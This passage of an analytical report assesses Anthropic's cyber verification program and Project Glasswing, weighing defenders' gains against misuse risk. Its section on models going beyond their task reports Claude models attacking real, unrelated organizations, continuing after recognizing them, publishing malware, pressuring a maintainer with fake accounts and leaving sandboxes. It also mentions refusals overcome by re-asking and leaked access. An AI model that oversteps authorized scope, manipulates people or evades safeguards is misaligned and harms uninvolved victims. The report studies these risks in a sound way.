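2. Defenders who get past the blocks use Claude to make software safer.
3. Vetting and monitoring keep misuse rare.
4. The misuse that still happens adds little to what attackers can already do.

The first two describe the benefit, and the last two limit the harm, which the next section examines. If defenders don't make software safer, there is no benefit to justify even a small risk of misuse.

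### Work that the default blocks prevent

Penetration testers, who attack systems with permission, clearly gain from approval. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 on simulated break-ins, the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts made without approval. With the Red Team Access settings, The Hacker News reports, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50, about the same rate as with no safeguards.

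There is less evidence about defenders whose work doesn't involve attacking systems. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and might turn away legitimate security work. Security workers have complained about blocks on malware analysis and debugging, but their complaints don't show how often legitimate work is blocked.

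A block does not always stop the job either. An analyst whose question about a worm triggers a classifier can ask Opus 4.8, try another company's model or read the code unaided. The work then takes extra hours, which matter far more during a break-in than during a routine review.

### The flaws that Glasswing's partners found

Most of the evidence that defenders make good use of strong models comes from Project Glasswing. When Anthropic opened the new program in October, it announced that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 had so far been rated critical or high severity.

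The partner figure comes from a survey of only some partners, so Anthropic called it a likely undercount. In the passage that The Hacker News quotes, Anthropic expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher". Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, so if Anthropic simply scaled up by the number of partners, about 40 had answered.

That calculation works only if the partners who answered resemble those who didn't. Suppose five of the 40 partners who answered were very large software companies that found 20,000 flaws each, and the other 35 found about 830 each, for a total of about 129,000. If the 160 partners who didn't answer were all like the smaller ones, they would have found about 133,000 more. The true total would then be roughly double the survey's count rather than five times the count.

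The multiplier is also open to doubt because partners with good results had more reason to reply, and those who joined in June had two months at most to find anything. But partners presumably kept looking after the survey period ended in July. The full total is almost certainly above 129,000, but "at least five times" is too confident a lower bound.

The figure of 129,000 flaws is itself believable, since it averages about 3,200 for each of 40 partners. Anthropic wrote in its May update that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had already found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Cloudflare's team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These are the partners' own estimates, and they may partly reflect the extra attention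 companies pay to a new tool.

### What "verified" means

According to its public disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic sends the model's reported flaws in open-source software to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, decide whether it is a real bug and rate its severity. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The October figure of 5,500 is probably an earlier count of the same thing.

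A flaw can pass this check without being new or worth fixing. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the people who maintain the software are unlikely to fix, such as a mistake in code that outsiders can't normally reach. The rate also covers only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates that Claude had produced. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample, and the rate for the rest could be quite different.

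The flaws the partners found are harder to assess. Partners mostly examined their own software, so their own engineers most likely checked the flaws, each company by its own standard. One company might count every crash it could reproduce, and another only the flaws an intruder could use. Adding up such counts gives only a rough idea of scale.

Severity ratings depend on who assigns them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Serious flaws make up about a quarter of Anthropic's October total. This suggests that the partners didn't simply copy Claude's ratings, though they may not have rated everything yet.

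### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Some partners have fixed the flaws they found. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. That was more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, though the comparison isn't controlled, because Mozilla's team had also gained practice in between.

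Outsiders can't see most partners' fixes. Cornelißen points out that when Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw it found in its own product, the repair doesn't appear on Anthropic's dashboard. Outsiders can measure only the open-source scanning, and the table shows its progress. The figures for May come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

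| Open-source scanning | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers roughly 3,500 more reports and learned of 532 more patches.

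A low share is partly to be expected, because flaws reported at the very end of October could not have been fixed that month. The older reports give a fairer measure. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws from that group, about 60% of them would have had no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its totals, so the exact share is uncertain, but many of these flaws clearly stayed open for months.

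The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can miss patches. On the dashboard, Anthropic says that 629 is only the number it knows of, and that some maintainers have shipped a fix without publishing an advisory. But even if Anthropic had missed half of all patches, the true share in November would be about 25%, and three-quarters of the reported flaws would still be open.

The dashboard can also overstate how much defenders gain. It shows patches that maintainers have released, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't guarantee that users have widely installed them. A hospital still running last year's version of a patched program is as exposed as before, and perhaps more so, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

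Two days after it opened the new access tiers, Anthropic wrote of Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

### Garrity's count and Schneier's complaint

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked these results since April and is their most persistent critic. In the November post, he wrote that Anthropic had 37,966 findings and "just 217 fixes", and called this a staggering failure.

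The comparison is too harsh, because most of the 37,966 are candidates that maintainers have never heard of and so couldn't have fixed. The 217 is also too low. Cornelißen checked both numbers against the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. The dashboard's wider count of flaws that maintainers have patched is 629. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post by advertising its products.

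Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a bug that matches another of its own findings, meaning Claude found it twice. Garrity misreads the rise in duplicates, from two in September to about 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. The duplicates are still awkward for Anthropic, because they make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, and the large total of unreviewed candidates may contain many too.

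Garrity also tracks how many of the flaws attackers have used. By late September, Garrity had found 300 entries in the CVE catalog that credited Anthropic or Glasswing. Attackers had exploited two of them, one in the publishing software Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto. By 9 November the count had risen to 442, and attackers had still exploited only two. Garrity concludes that the danger Anthropic described in April "isn't adding up".

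The number is correct as far as anyone knows, but it can't settle the question. Few of the flaws Claude found would appear in attacks if most were useless to attackers, or if they were dangerous but maintainers fixed them in time, which is the purpose of the effort. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to sample the patched flaws and see how many a skilled attacker could have exploited in ordinary installations.

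Garrity searched advisories by hand and found 442 CVEs, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 230. Anthropic's public record is evidently incomplete, so its count of patches may also be too low.

Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, raised a different objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He accepted on 8 June that the project was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but noted that almost none had a patch. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he wrote, and he called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust.

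Publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them. In its ledger, it tries to compromise by publishing a hash for each finding, which is a short code calculated from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash proves that Anthropic had written something down by the date it published the code, but not that the flaw is real, which outsiders can judge only after the release.

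Schneier's objection is therefore somewhat weaker for the open-source findings, as Anthropic publishes more of them. It still applies fully to the partners' 129,000 findings, which make up about 96% of the October total and have no public record. An anonymized table of how many flaws each partner found, confirmed and fixed would answer much of the objection without revealing any unfixed flaws.

Schneier also wrote that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A commenter replied that nobody could be sure of that either without the missing data.

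### Why maintainers can't keep up

For most of the year, Anthropic's main difficulty was checking findings before sending them out. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. It sends them reports that no person has reviewed, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once.

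Maintainers who sign up get their reports sooner but must check them themselves. By 2 November, Anthropic's count of reports sent directly had fallen to 3,225, mainly because many turned out to describe the same bugs as its other reports. Maintainers had presumably already wasted time checking some of these duplicates.

Checking reported vulnerabilities can take a lot of work. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool that many other programs use. In May, the curl team spent hours on five Mythos findings labeled "confirmed" and ended up with one low-severity vulnerability. In November, Stenberg said that Anthropic had sent 45 more reports. Of the first 34, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still needed an assessment.

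About three-quarters of the curl reports that Stenberg had assessed were wrong, while the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because VulnCheck connects the curl reports to OSS Scanner, which skips the firms' review. A firm may also confirm a bug that the maintainer wouldn't call a security problem. People have searched curl for flaws for many years, so it probably has fewer serious ones left than most projects. Even so, the curl results suggest that the 94.2% rate doesn't apply to unreviewed reports.

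For comparison, Cornelißen cites KIberschutz, a small AI scanning project that Cornelißen's own site runs. KIberschutz reported 120 findings in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Before reporting a finding, it checks the finding again and attaches a proof that the maintainer can reproduce. Cornelißen has an interest in this result too, and the 15 projects may have been unusually responsive. But the gap between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest that careful checking gets a larger share of findings fixed, and that it limits how many flaws anyone can report.

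Companies that repair their own software have an easier time because they can order their engineers to do it. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). That count may include many problems less serious than vulnerabilities, such as outdated settings. Volunteer maintainers can't reassign staff this way, and they will soon have less time to fix serious flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to work on a critical or high-severity flaw before its details become public.

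AI models could write more of the fixes, but people still have to review them. The Hacker News cites research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode that found AI-written patches can introduce new risks. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which may reduce the workload if enough of the money goes toward fixes.

### Whether approving more teams adds to this

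Glasswing's results are good evidence that Mythos finds flaws, but weaker evidence that defenders gain from the October program, which gives a different advantage to a different group of people.

In April, Glasswing partners got a model far better than anything outsiders could use. A team that joins today faces fewer blocks, but its rivals without approval can already search source code with Opus 5.5. Much of what the partners did in spring therefore no longer requires special access. The table shows what approval changes at each step from finding a flaw to removing it.

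| Step | Opus 5.5 without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Search source code for flaws | Allowed | Allowed, with fewer mistaken blocks |
| Search compiled software | Blocked | Probably allowed |
| Check whether a flaw is dangerous | Often blocked | Allowed, though an exploit needs Red Team Access |
| Write a fix | Allowed | Allowed, with fewer mistaken blocks |
| Release and install the fix | Depends on people | Depends on people |

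Approval helps most with checking reported flaws, which is encouraging because checking was the bottleneck in Anthropic's own scanning. If a bank had 3,000 reported flaws, Claude could work out which 50 an intruder could exploit, and the bank's engineers could fix those first. They might then make the bank safer while fixing fewer flaws in total, so counting patches would miss the benefit.

Approval doesn't directly help with the last step, repairing the flaws. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reported the day after the October announcement that experts still saw repair as the bottleneck. Repair could get slower if thousands of newly approved researchers send their findings to the same few maintainers. In October the curl project stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of what it called an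 "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Approving a company's own security team carries less of this risk, since the team mostly creates work for its own colleagues.

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners because their software was unusually important, and many had large security departments. The next thousand members will on average protect fewer people and have fewer engineers to repair their software. But they may start with more unfixed flaws, since small organizations can rarely afford a thorough penetration test. So the average benefit per team could fall by less than the difference in size suggests.

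Some benefits don't involve vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that a bank in Glasswing credited Mythos with helping to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Incident responders with Defense Access might catch similar attacks. But the bank may not have needed reduced safeguards for this, because the default ones are supposed to allow analysis of logs and suspicious messages.

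Nearly all of these results predate the October tiers. The November dashboard is newer, but it tracks Anthropic's own scanning, not the program members' work. ArmorCode, which joined the earlier program in August, told Lagonsin how it planned to use its access, but it was too early for results.

Anthropic could measure the effect of the tiers fairly easily, because demand for Red Team Access has created a queue. Some testing firms got approval in October, while similar firms were still waiting weeks later. Anthropic could ask both groups how many serious flaws they confirmed during those weeks and how many their clients had fixed a month afterward. Firms with better paperwork probably got approval faster, so the groups wouldn't match perfectly, and Anthropic would need to compare each firm with its own record from before it applied. If the approved firms confirmed many more flaws but their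 clients fixed no more of them, Anthropic would know that the blocks hadn't been limiting how many flaws those clients fixed.

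## Whether the access can be misused or exceeded

The case for the Cyber Verification Program also depends on misuse staying rare and adding little to what attackers can already do.

Nobody seems to have publicly reported misuse of a CVP account. That is only mildly reassuring, because the new tiers are two months old and few people could detect misuse. The victim of a break-in usually can't tell which AI model helped the intruder, let alone which access tier the intruder had. Anthropic can look for misuse in stored conversations, but its help article includes no commitment to publish what it finds.

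The access could lead to harm in four ways. An applicant could lie to get approved, an employee of an approved company could turn dishonest, or a thief or reseller could pass approved access on to criminals. Claude could also attack something outside the task that an honest team had authorized.

### Applicants who lie

Hostile groups use commercial AI models. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude to run intrusions. AI agents carried out 80–90% of each operation, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) lists this case among those where an AI company found the attackers and cut them off. OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025.

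The Claude campaign became public in 2025, before Anthropic had a verification program. It is good evidence that capable attackers want to use Claude, but it can't tell us how many of them would pass the vetting.

Stricter vetting should leave fewer misusers, but more dangerous ones on average. An intelligence service could easily register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers, which a teenager who wants to deface a website won't do. Defense Access is easier to get under false pretenses, though its classifiers still stopped most of the simulated attacks in Anthropic's test.

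### Insiders

There is no public case of an insider misusing the program either, and little evidence for estimating how often it will happen.

Even a very low rate of dishonesty among approved users would produce some cases if the program grew large. If 200 firms each had 75 approved users, there would be 15,000 users in total. If one in 10,000 turned dishonest each year, there would be an average of 1.5 cases a year. Background checks should lower the rate, but a tester can run into debt or fall out with an employer after passing one.

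A dishonest penetration tester is dangerous even without Claude, because testers know about their clients' unfixed flaws and often hold working passwords. Claude would probably add more to the harm a tester could do to other companies, because a model that finds and exploits flaws quickly could let one person attack many of them.

### Stolen, leaked and resold access

The closest precedent for a leak involves Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to its first Glasswing partners. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group in a private online forum gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group was reportedly still using the model two weeks later, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating.

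If the report is right, the restriction failed on its first day, when only about 50 organizations had access. The group may have kept its access for so long partly because it wasn't using the model for cyberattacks, so monitoring for them had little to flag. The CVP's rules on logins and keys should make a similar leak harder, but the program is meant for far more organizations, any of which could leak access.

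Criminals already trade in access to AI models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground marketplaces sold jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named "illegal API resellers" as one source of the models used in recent attacks.

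These reports describe the market in general rather than CVP accounts. But an approved account should sell for more than an ordinary one because fewer of the buyer's requests would be blocked. One dishonest member could also sell access to dozens of criminals, so there could be many bad users even if only a small share of accounts are bad. The seller would risk being caught, since dozens of strangers working on unrelated targets would look odd in the stored conversations of a small testing firm.

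### What attackers use instead

How much a leaked account helps a buyer depends on what they could use instead. The main alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers.

The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to cheap open models or resold access, combined with widely available hacking frameworks. These frameworks, originally built for red teams, direct an AI model through an attack. Martin writes that the agency had seen no new kinds of weakness in these attacks. It found the frameworks fast and exhaustive but noisy, and so easy to detect. It judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

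The NCSC saw ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July 2026, more than any other framework. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October, and investigators linked ARTEX to the attacks. Vehent writes that the attackers mainly ran it with DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a mid-tier open-weight model. They got in through online services that failed to check whether a user was entitled to the records requested, a type of flaw testers have been reporting for 20 years.

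Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, 1,608 of which were live and publicly accessible. ARTEX is clearly easy to obtain, though Check Point sells security products, and some of these systems may belong to honest testers, since ARTEX is also a penetration testing tool.

Vehent argues that account bans work only "while the attacker chooses to be a customer." Someone who runs an open-weight model has no account for a company to close. By the same reasoning, attacks using open-weight models would continue even if Anthropic rejected every dishonest applicant.

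Attackers evidently don't need Claude to break into poorly defended organizations. But these attacks don't show what the same people would do with a better model, because a group using DeepSeek will succeed mostly against targets that DeepSeek can handle, and those are the attacks investigators see. The trade in resold access also suggests that some attackers want something the free models don't give them, although they may only be paying for convenience.

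### How far open-weight models trail

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of open-weight models with that of closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 separate hacking tasks and several simulated networks, including one that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into.

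That month AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights were due for release. CAISI (2026) rated it "significantly below" the most recent leading models. Shen (2026) reports the scores in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Barry's newer estimate for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.3, one of the models the ARTEX attackers used in a supporting role.

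| Open-weight model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate tasks | 4 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Almost 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, separate tasks | 5 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months behind |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months behind |

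Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI calculated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who doesn't care which company to break into may do better with 70 DeepSeek runs than with one run of a more capable model. The open-weight models' own safeguards barely interfered, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

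A six-month lead can matter because models can improve a great deal in that time. Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the top US models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls than the institute's older ones. GPT-6 Astra, one generation newer, solved it in every completed run.

A leaked account probably adds little to an attack on a company that leaves its records open to anyone, but it could add a lot to an attack on a well-defended bank. Intelligence services are among the attackers most interested in well-defended targets, and they are also the best able to pass vetting under a false identity. Claude would add less if they already have strong tools of their own, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

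The NCSC's warnings also depend on which models it is discussing. In November, it wrote that the attackers' tools gave them "no new capability", but it was describing attacks that used models already available to them. In December, Peter Haigh warned in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the leading models had changed the risk for all organizations.

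Any particular model gives a misuser only a temporary advantage. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in late September 2026, so if open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, attackers will be able to download a comparable one in March or April 2027. But Anthropic adds new models to the program as they come out, so a misuser who avoids detection can keep moving to the latest one.

### When the model goes beyond its task

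In a penetration test, the client lists the systems that the testers may attack. All other systems are off limits, even if the testers find a way in. An approved firm can intend to keep to the list and still cause a break-in if the model it uses attacks a system that isn't on it.

Claude models have broken into real systems during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained access to the systems of three organizations unrelated to the tests.

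In each case, Claude had to find secret information hidden on a simulated network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner Irregular. The models treated real computers as part of the exercise, at least at first.

They reacted differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 eventually recognized a real company in all four of its runs and continued the attack each time.
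- Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model realized that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which probably understates the danger because most of the runs may never have given the model a real target to attack. Anthropic also says neither of the two victims it had contacted by then had noticed the intrusion. If an approved firm's model broke into a system in the same way, the victim might not notice either, and Anthropic or the firm would have to find the intrusion in its own records.

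At the end of July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the training that is supposed to make a model behave as intended. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that by 1 September the company was attributing them partly to misalignment. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

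AISI had its own incident in July. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI knew of no resulting harm. It had switched off the models' misuse safeguards and given them open internet access. ICAEW, an accountancy body, notes that customers can't buy the models in that configuration.

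*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes AISI's later replay of the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the task didn't reduce how often it attacked, even though it often called such an attack harmful when AISI asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often. Penetration testers therefore couldn't rely on a written instruction alone with Mythos 5, although Anthropic had suggested that a clearer statement of what was in scope would probably have prevented its own incidents.

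These tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did in the three incidents. That addresses the concern for most customers, but less well for teams with Red Team Access, because the classifiers at that tier let through every simulated attack in Anthropic's test. A classifier that allows a model to attack a client's server may not detect when the model moves on to a server that belongs to someone else.

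Newer models seem to respect limits better. Help Net Security reports how often each model used files or credentials from outside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened for the test (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
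| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement since Mythos 5 is large, while the difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much. Anthropic designed the test to give the models an opening to go too far, so 3% isn't the rate to expect in everyday work. But if a testing firm ran 50 jobs with similar openings, a model with a 3.1% rate would have about a 79% chance of going too far at least once. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and it may behave less carefully when it doesn't suspect this.

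No comparable figures seem to be public for Mythos 5.1 or Sonnet 5.5, although Anthropic added both to the program in October. Mythos 5.1 came out between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so its rate could plausibly be close to either. Anthropic found a low rate of overstepping while monitoring Mythos 5.1 internally, but it counted single responses, so the rate doesn't show how often the model oversteps during a long job, which can contain hundreds of them. Most responses also offer no opportunity to overstep. Until Anthropic publishes sandbox results for both models, a team that wants to leave Claude working unattended has better evidence for Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2. Former Glasswing members who kept Mythos 5 on their old terms have the most reason to switch.

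Vetting doesn't address this risk, because it establishes only who the users are and what they intend. Suppose the hospital hires an approved firm to test its login server, and Claude finds a password there that also unlocks computers at the hospital's software supplier. The hospital can't authorize an attack on its supplier. An honest tester would stop and ask, but if Claude is working alone overnight, the tester won't be there to make that decision until morning.

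Red Team Access requires controls on outbound network traffic, which could help. A firm that allowed connections only to the client's listed systems would stop Claude from reaching the supplier directly, though Claude might still get there through the hospital's own network. The firm could also have a person approve each new target, but it would lose some of the speed that made Claude attractive.

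### How much misuse the program could bear

A simple calculation shows how rare misuse has to be. Let *b* be the benefit from giving one honest user access, *h* the harm caused by one misuser, and *a* the share of that harm that would have happened anyway, because the attacker would have used another model. If *s* is the share of users who are misusers, the average benefit per user is (1 − *s*)*b*, and the average added harm is *sh*(1 − *a*). The benefit is larger as long as

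*s* < *b* / (*b* + *h*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one honest user does 1 unit of good (*b* = 1) and one misuser does 1,000 units of harm (*h* = 1,000).

| Share of harm that would have happened anyway (*a*) | Access pays while misusers are below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

The share of misusers the program can tolerate therefore depends on how much Claude adds to what attackers could already do with an open-weight model. The program can tolerate many if Claude adds nothing, but even one in 1,000 is too many if attackers would rely on Claude for everything.

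But defenders can also download open-weight models or use Opus 5.5 with its blocks on, so the benefit *b* should count only what approval adds to those options. If 90% of the defensive work would have happened anyway, *b* falls from 1 to 0.1. With *a* at 0.9, the limit then drops from 1% back to 0.1%, so the two sides' alternatives cancel out. Anyone who argues that leaks are harmless because similar models are freely available has to explain why approved defenders still gain much from Claude.

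Accidents also lower the limit. If one honest user in 2,000 had a model go beyond its task and do 1,000 units of harm, the average harm would be 0.5 units per honest user, half the original benefit. If it happened to one in 1,000, the program would have no net benefit even if Anthropic kept out every misuser.

A single calculation for the whole program also hides differences between the tiers. Most of the blocks still apply to someone who misuses Defense Access, so *h* should be fairly low there, and Anthropic can use lighter checks. One person misusing Specialized Access might help shut down a power grid, so Anthropic would need to keep the share of misusers far lower in that tier. The tier's small size and slow reviews are consistent with that.

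Nobody has published a measurement of any of the four quantities. Glasswing's partners counted the flaws they found, not the harm they prevented, so *b* is unknown. The harm from a misuser is especially hard to estimate because a few disasters could outweigh hundreds of minor cases, so a record of minor cases would be a poor guide to the average. Tests of open-weight models suggest that *a* is higher for weak targets than for strong ones, but they don't give a value for either.

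The share of misusers would be the easiest to estimate, because Anthropic knows how many users it has approved and stores most of their conversations. It could pick users at random, have reviewers examine their work closely, and publish the number of misusers they found. If there were none among about 300 users, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the share was below 1%. To show that it was below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 users with no misuse, and reviewers who could recognize an attack disguised as a penetration test.

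## Other ways to give defenders strong models

The Cyber Verification Program vets people and then lets them direct the model themselves, within their tier. There are at least three other ways to get strong models to defenders. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code and returns only the results. OpenAI's Daybreak program also vets users but offers some of them models trained specially for security work. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then let anyone download the model.

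| Approach | Who can use it | What they can make the model do | What happens if access leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVP | Vetted people and organizations | Whatever their tier permits | An outsider gets the same permissions until Anthropic closes the account |
| Claude Security | Customers on Claude's Enterprise plan | Scan source code and suggest patches | An outsider can read the customer's flaws and run more scans |
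| OpenAI Daybreak | Vetted people and organizations | Defensive work, plus attack work in the top tier | An outsider gets the same permissions until OpenAI closes the account |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone | Anything it has the skill to do | Nothing changes, because the weights are public |

### Claude Security returns findings only

Claude Security has run on Mythos 5 since 21 August 2026. A customer picks a code repository, and Claude searches it and returns a list of flaws. Each entry gives the type of flaw, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. The customer can work on the fix in Claude Code with the models it normally has there, and a person must approve every patch.

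Anthropic argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access to a model, because they can try to steer it toward harm. In an open conversation, a criminal with an Enterprise account could ask the model to find a flaw, then to write an exploit, then to improve the exploit if it failed. Claude Security gives users no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore doesn't need to judge each customer's intentions, and can offer the scans to companies it hasn't vetted.

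Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. Customers would receive a patch or an alert without prompting Mythos themselves. The CVP accepts products only on similar terms.

A list of flaws can still help an attacker. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into a repository, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the company would detect this. An attacker could scan a widely used library, then use another model to write exploits for the flaws found. This adds little to what the attacker could do anyway, since any customer may now search source code for flaws with the newer Opus 5.5. For the same reason, honest customers gain less from a Mythos 5 scan than they did in August.

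A stolen Claude Security account mainly endangers the company that owns it. The thief could read about every unfixed flaw in the company's software, and would still know about those flaws after the account was closed.

Much security work doesn't fit this format. Claude Security scans codebases, so it can't investigate a break-in, analyze a captured worm or attack a network to test it. It also can't answer the hospital's question about its login page. The hospital may not have the source code, and even if it does, the danger depends partly on how its servers are set up. The security team would want to describe that setup to the model and ask what an intruder could do, which requires a conversation.

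### What each Daybreak tier includes

OpenAI's program began as Trusted Access for Cyber. By May 2026 it had three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a preview of a more permissive model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and suggested safer help, such as a tool that checks which version a site runs. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on. It still refused to run the exploit against a live website, a request that GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted.

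In this example, OpenAI's limits depended on the exploit's target. A team with OpenAI's middle level of access could have tried the exploit on a copy of its own server, which would require Red Team Access at Anthropic.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's current help page lists what each tier includes.

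| Models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
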